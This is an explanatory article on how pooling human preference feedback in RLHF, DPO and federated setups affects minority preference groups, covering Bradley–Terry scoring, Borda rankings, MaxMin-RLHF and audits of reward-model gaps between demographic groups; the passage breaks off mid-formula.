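# How minority preference groups fare when human feedback is combined to align AI models

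## Preference feedback, groups and federated learning

Companies train AI chat systems partly by having people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The system learns what kind of answer to give from many thousands of these marks. This works well where people agree, but they often disagree, and some of the disagreement follows a pattern. One group may regularly want short, direct answers, while another wants detail and worked examples. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, treats such differences as legitimate tastes rather than disputes about quality. If a developer merges all the marks into one standard, people with less common tastes may get a system tuned to other people's preferences.

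When annotators disagree, it is hard to tell whether their tastes differ or whether the cause is carelessness or chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so at least some of the disagreement was random error that averaging removes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* that these annotators also met from time to time to reach a consensus. Users of a chat system don't hold such meetings. How smaller groups fare depends on persistent disagreement, which remains when researchers ask the same people again.

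### From comparisons to scores

Most training methods turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula published in 1952. Every answer gets a number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer x to answer y is

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both answers does not change it.

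A reward model is a neural network that produces these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each recorded comparison, the training penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The finished reward model can score answers that no human has compared.

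Suppose that 80 of 100 people always prefer answer x, which is direct, and the other 20 always prefer answer y, which is full of caveats. If each person contributes one comparison, x wins 80% of them, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put x ahead by about 1.39 points. The same lead would fit 100 identical people who each pick x four times out of five. Recording who made each comparison would not distinguish the two cases unless people had judged more than once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, trace the difficulty to the standard methods' assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noisy readings of one common truth.

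### From scores to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that puts the scores to use. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then generate pairs of answers with it, collect human choices and fit the reward model. In the last phase they train the language model, which in this role goes by the name of "policy", to produce answers with high scores. An unrestricted hunt for high scores would drag the policy away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, so the quantity to maximise includes a charge for drifting:

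average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A one-point lead in reward over another answer therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues conclude from this that errors in combining people's judgments can look minor in the reward model but be much larger in the finished policy.

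Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to solve for the reward. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same question, so developers can put the difference into the Bradley–Terry penalty and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. But standard DPO doesn't help with disagreement, because it rests on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and its training data don't distinguish the 80 from the 20 either.

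### Preference groups and minorities

A preference group is a set of people who judge model answers more like one another than like everyone else. Researchers identify such groups in two ways. A declared group is defined in advance by a known attribute, such as country, age or political party. A latent group is found by an algorithm that looks for people who make similar judgments, without using any such attribute. The two methods can produce different groups. For example, the 20 people who like y may be spread across every country and age band in the sample, in which case grouping by country or age will not find them.

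Demographic groups and inferred groups can both mislead. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) acknowledge that a demographic label makes clear who is being compared, but people who share a label can differ a great deal, and the label's meaning can shift from one survey to the next. An inferred group may predict choices well without corresponding to any stable community or value.

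Researchers sometimes simulate the groups so that they know who belongs to each one. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 people in four groups. Each group prefers either elementary or PhD-level explanations, and either humorous or sober ones, so people from different groups can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers. The study also uses 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries, whose underlying groups are unknown.

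A minority group is a preference group that makes up a small share of the people or supplies a small share of the feedback, and the two shares can differ. If each of the 20 makes four times as many comparisons as each of the 80, the two sides supply equal amounts of feedback and the combined record shows a tie. If each of the 20 makes half as many, they are still 20% of the people but supply 11% of the feedback.

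### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to build models that serve people with differing values, not only an average person. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), and later surveys have kept the division.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, so every user sees both x and y. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable. Somebody has to decide what falls inside the window, and a badly drawn one produces false balance. A steerable model follows a view that the user or developer specifies, so it gives y on request. Somebody has to decide which views can be requested, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories encourage stereotypes of the people they represent. A distributionally pluralistic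 model reproduces the population's spread of answers, giving x in 80% of cases and y in 20%. This suits simulating opinion surveys, but it does less for anyone among the 20% who answer y, because they would still receive x four times out of five.

Wu and Bodhwani found the research unevenly spread. Only 29 of the 70 works they surveyed named both a form of pluralism and a real human population to measure it against. Sorting these by form and population gave 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. Surveys also differ on where personalisation belongs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism in which the system follows a single user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate but related field, because predicting one person's preferences correctly is no evidence that a system represents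 the disagreement among many. Their reading seems safer when the question is how a group fares.

### Federated learning

Everything so far supposes that the developer holds the comparisons. Federated learning drops that supposition. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for data on mobile phones. Each participant, or client, keeps its data and sends back only changes to a model. Their algorithm, FedAvg, is still the standard one, and it repeats the same round many times:

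1. The server broadcasts the current model to a random sample of clients.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps and returns the new parameters.
3. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each client by its share of the training examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

Wu and colleagues adapted the procedure to preferences. A user asks a language model questions and picks one of two answers to each. The user's device trains a small model to predict these choices and sends only that model's parameters to the server. A client can also be a whole group, as in *APPA* (2026), where the server uses group-level rewards and has no access to the raw judgments.

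McMahan and colleagues noted that some people use an application far more than others and so hold more examples. FedAvg therefore gives them more weight in the third step. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead gives all clients equal weight in its general goal for federated learning. In the case where the 20 compare half as often, they get 11% of the total weight under FedAvg and 20% under equal weighting. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) concludes from its experiments that how group feedback is combined directly governs both fairness between groups and overall performance.

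Preference data is kept local for privacy and legal reasons. It includes users' questions, and people ask chat systems about matters they would not tell a company. Wu and colleagues cite the European Union's data-protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act, which may bar training on private data without consent, and Kim and colleagues add restrictions on moving data between jurisdictions. Keeping data local protects privacy only partly. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that, for one simple kind of text model, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed, and Li and colleagues report that attackers can extract sensitive information from shared parameters more generally. Local storage also means that the server never sees the judgments, so it has to infer who prefers y from whatever the clients send.

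### What the usual measures hide

Suppose 80 people prefer x to y, 20 prefer y to x, and a reward model always scores x above y. Its mean accuracy, the share of people's choices it predicts correctly, is 80%. Its accuracy is 100% for the group of 80 and 0% for the group of 20, so an average that counts the two groups equally is 50%, and the worst-group score is zero.

The mean can also mislead in the other direction. Kim and colleagues trained a single FedAvg model on their four simulated groups in equal numbers. Before any adaptation to individuals, its average accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing, but its accuracy was about 20% in one group and about 80% in another. The average concealed that the model favored some groups' preferences over others. Matching a population's overall split also doesn't ensure that a model represents each group correctly. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case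 with two equal groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still reproduces the overall 50–50 split.

Measuring accuracy per group exposes such failures, but it requires a list of groups, and each group's average can hide a smaller group within it. It is also less reliable for smaller groups. With 20 people and one test comparison each, a model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The worst-group score is subject to the same noise, and because it leaves out everyone else, it can rise while most people are served less well. *APPA* makes the same objection to training methods that focus only on the lowest-scoring group.

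A fourth measure, the win rate, uses an automated judge, usually another language model, instead of people. The judge compares the system's answers with a fixed set of rival answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the system wins. Wu and colleagues used a judge called Auto-J to compare their system's summaries with human-written ones, and GPT-4-turbo to compare its answers to questions with GPT-4's. Neither figure depends on what the clients preferred. Because a win rate measures fit to the judge's standard, it could rise without any gain for the 20. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to check automated judges against human assessments, particularly for viewpoints unfamiliar to the judge.

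### Five views

Researchers and developers take five main approaches to handling majority and minority preferences. The standard practice is to train one model on everyone's pooled feedback and accept that the more common preference will usually prevail. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) keeps a single model but trains it to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst. Wu and colleagues cluster clients by preference and train a separate preference model for each cluster. Kim and colleagues train one shared model across all clients and then adapt it to each person, which fits Gârbacea's argument that models should be aligned to individuals. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models, chosen so that the share of them that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it.

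## One model trained on everyone's pooled feedback

Pooling is the default for good reasons, mainly that a reward model usually scores new answers more accurately after learning from more comparisons. Suppose the group of 80 prefers one of two answers 90% of the time, the group of 20 prefers it 80% of the time, and each person makes one comparison. A researcher who estimates the smaller group's rate from its own 20 comparisons will typically miss by about nine percentage points, because 20 is a small sample. A researcher who uses all 100 comparisons will also miss by about nine points, mostly because the larger group raises the estimate. With fewer people, or with groups that differ less, the pooled estimate of the smaller group's rate becomes the more accurate one.

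Pooling works well where people share most of their standards. Hardly anyone wants a wrong sum or a garbled paragraph, so a small group benefits when members of a larger one mark such answers down. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that training on a single reward has succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group, performs significantly worse when the groups supply very unequal amounts of data, and that using traits the groups have in common improves reward estimates. This is a good argument for sharing data between groups, though it doesn't follow that developers should ignore who supplied it.

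Developers who pool feedback also don't have to ask annotators about their religion, politics or ethnicity. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce differences between groups, but acknowledge that it needs group labels, which may be unavailable because of privacy, cost or missing data.

The remaining argument for one model is that it follows the same public standard for every user. If a chat system refuses to help one person forge a prescription, it should refuse the next person too, and an auditor can check one model more easily than a separate model for each set of preferences. This argument is strong for safety rules but much weaker for length and tone, where two users can get different answers without obvious harm to the public.

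### What one score records

Real people are less consistent than the 100 in the earlier example. Suppose now that each of the 80 prefers the direct answer x with probability 0.9, and each of the 20 prefers it with probability 0.1. Across everyone's comparisons, the rate at which x wins is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Bradley–Terry scores fitted to this rate put x ahead by ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 points. Separate reward models would put x ahead by 2.20 points for the 80 and y ahead by 2.20 points for the 20.

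*MaxMin-RLHF* shows more generally that, with unlimited data, the training penalty is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities equal the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. These weights result from counting every comparison once, so nobody has to choose them. If each of the 20 people in the minority makes half as many comparisons as each of the 80 in the majority, the pooled rate for x rises from 74% to 81%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

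### From a majority to near-unanimity

Training the policy can turn this majority into near unanimity. The best policy under the drift-penalized objective multiplies the reference model's odds of giving x by e^(1.05/β). The table shows how often that policy gives x when the reference model gives x and y equally often. The last column repeats the calculation for a pooled majority of only 52.2%.

| β | x wins 74% of comparisons | x wins 52.2% of comparisons |
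|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 54% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 99.98% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the split in the feedback. At β = 0.1 it gives y about once in 35,000 answers, although y won 26% of the comparisons. A reference model that favours y offers little protection at the lower β. If that model gives y nine times out of ten, the trained policy gives x 24% of the time at β = 1, but 99.97% of the time at β = 0.1.

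*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference collapse", borrowed from Xiao and colleagues, for the extreme case in which training disregards minority preferences. The collapse in the example above comes from maximising the reward model's score with only a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, not from an error in the reward model, which has learned the pooled rate exactly.

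This outcome has a reasonable defence. A policy that always gives x matches the choice of a randomly drawn user 74% of the time. A policy that copies the 74–26 split matches it only 62% of the time, because it often gives y to people who want x. Copying the split lowers the match rate for the 80 from 90% to 69% and raises it for the 20 from 10% to 31%. If everyone must get the same mixture of answers and only the average match rate counts, always giving x is the best policy, so anyone who objects on behalf of the 20 has to reject one of those two conditions.

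### Counting votes and averaging utilities

That defence counts matches, but pooling does not in general maximise average satisfaction. Suppose the 80 prefer x only mildly, choosing it 65% of the time, while the 20 choose it 1% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.522, so the reward model scores x higher, though only by 0.09 points.

Now treat each group's own Bradley–Terry scores as a measure of how much its members gain from one answer rather than the other. The 80 put x ahead by ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 points, and the 20 put y ahead by ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 points. The average, weighted by group size, is

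0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.42,

which favours y. The two methods disagree because probabilities can't go above 100%. A group that becomes more certain and moves from 90% to 99% adds 2.4 points to its lead in score but only nine percentage points to its rate of choice, and the pooled model averages the rates.

The calculation assumes that Bradley–Terry correctly describes choices within each group and that one point of score is worth the same to everybody. A defender of pooling can reasonably reject either assumption. Someone who picks British spelling over American 99 times out of 100, for instance, has a very consistent preference but may hardly care about it. So the calculation doesn't prove that y is the better answer, but it does show that pooled scores aren't averages of the groups' scores, and that a developer who wants to maximise average utility can't assume that a pooled reward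 model will do it.

### More than two answers

When there are only two answers, the pooled model ranks the one that wins more comparisons first. With three or more, it ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training produces exactly this ranking under ideal conditions. They trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

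Training stops when no change to any answer's score would reduce the penalty. At that point, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate always rises with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often on average must end up with a higher score.

The effect on the 20 is easier to see with a third answer, z, a compromise that is direct but has one caveat. The 80 rank x first, then z, then y. The 20 rank z first, then y, then x. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking, and each rival is equally likely to come up. The majority's favourite, x, comes first because it beats both rivals 80% of the time. Answer z beats x 20% of the time and y every time, for an average of 60%.

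Now suppose the set contains four slightly different wordings of y instead of one. Answer x still beats each rival 80% of the time, but z now beats four of its five rivals every time, and its average rises to 84%. The pooled model ranks z above x, although 80 of the 100 people still prefer x to z and nobody's preferences have changed. The extra wordings help the other 20 people here, but could hurt them in other cases. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a natural risk with language models, which can paraphrase one answer in many ways. The ranking may therefore partly depend on how researchers sampled the answers.

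Pooling therefore doesn't always give the majority what it wants. Borda scores reward broad acceptability, so a minority may escape an answer it strongly dislikes if there is a compromise that most people find tolerable. The same property works against answers that a few people love and many dislike. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda can favour bland answers over distinctive ones, and a small group with unusual tastes has more reason than most to object. The theorem assumes that researchers know the population's preference between every pair of answers and that each answer can have any score. Real reward models learn from a small sample of pairs and use the same parameters for every answer, so their rankings can differ from Borda's.

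Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, which changes the rule for combining preferences. In the ideal case, the model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Voting also removes much of the evidence of disagreement, so part of the collapse happens before anyone trains a policy. If 74% of the population prefers x and three randomly drawn people judge each pair, x wins the majority vote 83% of the time. With five people, it wins 89% of the time.

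### The impossibility theorem for a single reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* also contains a theorem about how far a single pooled reward must be from what a distinctive group wants. The proof starts with the distance between the pooled reward's parameters, φ*, and the parameters that would fit group u, φ_u:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D.

Here η_u is group u's share of the feedback, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between group u's choices and those of a chosen reference group, minus the distance between the reference group's choices and those of the remaining group farthest from it. For two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' rates of choosing x.

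In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, that difference is 0.8. The pooled rate of 0.74 misses the preference of the 20 by 0.64, which is the difference of 0.8 multiplied by the 0.8 share of feedback from everyone else. It misses the preference of the 80 by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the two groups had 50 people each and the same rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the error would be 0.4 for both. A smaller group has a larger error, but groups of any size have some error if they disagree.

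The theorem then extends this result to the finished policy. It defines the alignment gap as the difference between two totals, both measured with the group's own reward and both including the penalty for drift. One is what the group would get from a policy trained only for it, and the other is what it gets from the pooled policy. The proof leads to

alignment gap ≥ λ ε²(1 − η_u)² / (64 β² L D²).

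The paper omits the squares on ε and (1 − η_u), but its proof squares the distance between the parameters, so both should be squared. Both quantities are at most one, so squaring them weakens the bound. The factor λ depends on how much independent information the features carry, and L grows when the policy makes some answers very unlikely.

The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of limited size, that the data is unlimited, and that the policy gives every answer at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that one group is farther from the reference group than any other. The paper calls this group the minority, but it is defined by distance, so a large group could qualify. A small group whose tastes lie between those of two larger ones may not qualify, and the theorem then does not imply that it suffers any loss.

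"Impossibility" is a strong word for the theorem's result, which compares the pooled policy with a policy built for one group alone. If two groups want opposite things, any single policy, including the more protective one that the same paper proposes, must fall short of that ideal for at least one of them. The theorem also doesn't show that the loss is large. If some features merely duplicate others, λ is zero and so is the guaranteed loss. The argument concerns people who disagree about answers to the same question. A user who adds "keep it short" has asked a different question, and a single model can learn to treat it differently.

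### What experiments and audits have measured

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured these losses in a simulation with 60 artificial raters. Twenty favoured concise answers, 20 favoured detailed ones and 20 favoured technical, formal ones. Choices were 80% to 85% consistent within each group. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and the researchers held back a quarter of the raters for testing. A simple reward model trained on the pooled choices predicted 46.9% of the test choices correctly, while separate reward models for three clusters that an algorithm found in the data predicted 67.9%. With separate models, the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

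Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets majority preferences dominate, but their design can't quite show this. They call one group the majority and the other two minorities, yet all three have 20 raters, so being outnumbered by a single group can't be what harmed the worst-served groups.

The pooled accuracy is also odd because it is lower than guessing would give. A model that had learned which answer most raters prefer in each pair should get at least half of the choices right, however strongly the groups disagree. So the pooled model seems to have failed to learn even these majority preferences, perhaps because it was too simple or had too little data. The test set is also small, with about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy could be off by about ten points. An error of that size is too small to explain the overall improvement of 21 points, but it might explain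 the narrower gap between groups.

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts, scoring every answer from one to five on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. In a regression that controlled for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

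These averages hide considerable variation within the declared groups. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Participants gave differing ratings in 85.3% of cases, but that figure includes one-point differences on a five-point scale, so it overstates how often people hold opposing views.

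The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO, trying different ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. A more negative figure means a larger reduction in toxicity compared with a model without fine-tuning.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
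| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating, about three per answer, reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The extra data does not seem to explain most of this difference, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating while leaving only one label per answer, the same number as majority voting. Keeping only the unanimous cases also did poorly, but that result is less informative because this method discards most of the data.

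The experiment compares ways of pooling feedback, though it is often relevant to arguments against pooling. The model that did best was itself a pooled model, trained on every rating with no record of who gave it. The result counts against majority voting and against discarding contested cases. It doesn't show how minorities fared, because the researchers measured toxicity with an automated judge and didn't ask members of any group whether they preferred the new answers.

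In the same study, models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 0.035 less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084, more than twice as large. A developer who recruits a balanced panel but settles every disagreement by majority vote may be losing much of what the panel could have contributed.

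Li, Fang and colleagues tested nine publicly available reward models instead of training new ones. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the test data came from PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world rated answers from language models. For every pair of answers that a person had rated differently, they checked whether the reward model also gave the higher score to the answer that person had rated higher. They calculated this agreement rate for each declared group and then took the largest difference between any two groups. The table gives the smallest and largest of these differences among the nine models for five of the nine attributes they examined.

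| Attribute | Largest difference in agreement between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The measure exaggerates the differences by religion, which look the most serious, because the dataset has many more religious categories than genders, and some of them may be small. The largest difference among many small groups will be wide even if the model treats them all alike. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B's difference of 10.1 points by religion was not statistically significant, while FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM's difference of 10.0 points was highly significant. The differences by ethnicity are smaller but more convincing, because they were statistically significant in all nine models. However, the tests count comparisons rather than people, and comparisons by the same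 person aren't independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate.

The cause of the differences is harder to establish. Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that the people who label training data come disproportionately from certain regions, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody can tell which group a given training example came from. Participants in PRISM judged answers to their own prompts, so a group might also have a low agreement rate because it asked questions whose answers were hard to tell apart. The audit is good evidence that reward models predict some groups' choices better than others', but it isn't evidence that pooling is the reason.

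Better models may reduce the problem even if the method stays the same. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that eight leading reward models gave across demographic groups. The differences were statistically significant in every model but much smaller in two of the best performers, including ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. The audit by Li, Fang and colleagues also included ArmoRM and found differences of 8.4 points by religion and 5.6 by location. A model can apparently do well on one measure of fairness and still have sizeable gaps on another.

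Li, Fang and colleagues also tried to repair two existing reward models. They asked a language model to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then fine-tuned the reward models to score those answers more equally. Giving every answer the same score would achieve this perfectly, so a second term in the training objective keeps the parameters close to their original values.

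In the larger of the two models, which has three billion parameters, the average difference in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The model's score on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9, and its safety score fell from 92.7 to 87.5. The method narrowed the gaps while keeping a single model, but it made that model worse at recognising good answers.

### Small numbers, weak data and lost intensity

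Critics of pooling tend to treat three different problems as one, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The most familiar problem is that a small group is outvoted. The 20 in the first example would be outvoted even if researchers had a million comparisons from each of them. In a simulation in *MaxMin-RLHF*, a pooled reward model's accuracy for one group fell from 70% when the two groups were equal in size to 42% when the other group was ten times larger.

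Defenders of pooling can argue that every common standard leaves somebody outvoted, and that giving the 20 more weight takes something away from the 80. Extra weight may not help the 20 much either. If the two groups count equally, the pooled rate in the example is 50%, the scores are tied, and the trained policy behaves like the reference model. This defense is persuasive where everyone has to live under the same rule, but it does little to justify giving everyone the same length of answer when users could say which length they prefer.

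A separate problem is that a reward model can't reliably estimate the tastes of a group that supplies few comparisons. At first, this strengthens the case for pooling, because splitting the data would leave each small group with even less, and *SharedRep-RLHF* shows the value of borrowing from other groups.

But borrowing from the larger group's data helps only to the extent that the groups' tastes overlap. When the 80 choose x 90% of the time and the 20 choose it 10% of the time, an estimate from the smaller group's own 20 comparisons is typically off by about seven points, while the pooled rate is off by 64. Twenty comparisons are therefore plenty for a single question, but a model that has to cover thousands of different questions would need many more, along with a way to identify which questions divide the groups.

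Pooling can also lose information about how strong people's preferences are. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much they prefer it. When people choose inconsistently, the rate at which they pick an answer gives some indication of strength. But averaging those rates can hide a small group's near-certainty behind a large group's mild leaning, as in the example with rates of 0.65 and 0.01.

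Ali and colleagues found some evidence that finer-grained ratings are worth collecting. Models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for models trained on the same ratings converted to yes or no. But the binary version left out neutral ratings, so the models trained on it had fewer examples to learn from as well as less detail in each.

There is a good case against adding up raw ratings from different people, because nobody knows how to compare intensity between them. Ali and colleagues themselves note that many respondents avoid the ends of a rating scale, and if one group does this more than another, its members will seem to care less. People who learn that strong ratings carry more weight also have a reason to exaggerate, and counting each comparison once removes that incentive. But a developer could still ask each person which of their own preferences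 matter most to them. Someone who minds about caveats but not about length could then say so, and nobody would have to compare their feelings with another person's.

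## One model that protects the worst-served group

A developer can decide that everyone will use the same model and still object to pooling. On this view, a single model is acceptable if training raises the score of whichever group it currently serves worst. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. *MaxMin-RLHF* applied it to language models in 2024, in response to its own theorem that one pooled reward misrepresents a distinctive group. Its objective is to find the policy π that maximises

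min over groups u of R_u(π) − β × KL(π ‖ reference model),

where R_u(π) is the average reward that group u's own reward model gives to the policy's answers. Group sizes don't appear in this formula. A group of 20 counts for as much as a group of 80, provided that its reward model is accurate.

### How the training works

Training repeats a short cycle once each group has a reward model:

1. The current policy answers a batch of questions.
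2. Every group's reward model scores the answers, and the developer averages the scores for each group.
3. The group with the lowest average supplies the reward for the next update.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change small, adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting.

With declared groups, the developer knows whose comparisons to use for each reward model. For latent groups, *MaxMin-RLHF* uses expectation–maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that gives the highest joint probability to all of that person's choices. For example, if one model gives each of an annotator's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each of them 0.4, the joint probabilities are about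 0.028 and 0.0001, so the annotator is assigned to the first model. Each model then trains on the comparisons made by its assigned annotators, and the two steps repeat. This method requires a record of who made each comparison.

In the earlier example, the 80 choose the direct answer x 90% of the time and the 20 choose it 10% of the time. Suppose each group gives its favourite answer a score of 1.10 and the other answer −1.10, which matches those rates. A policy that always gives x scores 1.10 with the 80 and −1.10 with the 20, so the updates move it towards y. Once it gives y more than half the time, the 80 become the worst-served group and the updates move it back towards x. It settles at giving each answer half the time, whereas a policy trained on a pooled reward with β = 0.1 would give x almost every time.

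### The 2024 experiments

The smaller of the two experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue IMDb film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and always preferred the more positive review, while a simulated minority supplied the rest and always preferred the shorter one. Training on the pooled comparisons produced positive but long-winded reviews, whereas the maximin version produced positive, short ones. The two preferences were easy to reconcile because a short review can also be positive. The experiment therefore shows that pooling can miss a compromise that suits both groups, but it doesn't show how maximin handles groups that want opposite things.

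The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The researchers mixed 60 simulated users, split equally between two groups, and after four rounds the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly. They repeated this with three pairs of groups. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 50 questions against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table compares the win rates, in per cent, with those of pooled models trained on equal groups and on groups in a ratio of ten to one.

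| Pair and group | Maximin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, larger group | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1, smaller group | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2, larger group | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2, smaller group | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3, larger group | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 3, smaller group | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

("Larger" and "smaller" refer to the ten-to-one data.)

The gains of 10 to 15 points in the smaller groups come from comparing a maximin model trained on equal groups with a pooled model trained on very unequal ones. When the pooled model is also trained on equal groups, the gains range from 0.8 to 8 points. With 50 questions, a win rate is typically off by about seven points, so most of these smaller gains could be chance. Neither comparison includes a maximin model trained on ten-to-one data, the case that matters most for a minority.

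### When the worst-served group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examined that case by repeating the film-review experiment with minorities that supplied between 1% and 20% of the data. Under maximin training, smaller minorities scored worse, and the two groups' scores were nearly equal only when the minority's share reached about 20%.

The reason is that a group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error scales with the inverse square root of their number. If a minority supplied 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, the bound for the minority is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Maximin training makes the problem worse because, whenever the small group is the worst served, the policy learns from the least reliable reward model.

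The proposed remedy shares part of the reward model between groups. Group u's score for an answer is

r_u = φ · (B w_u),

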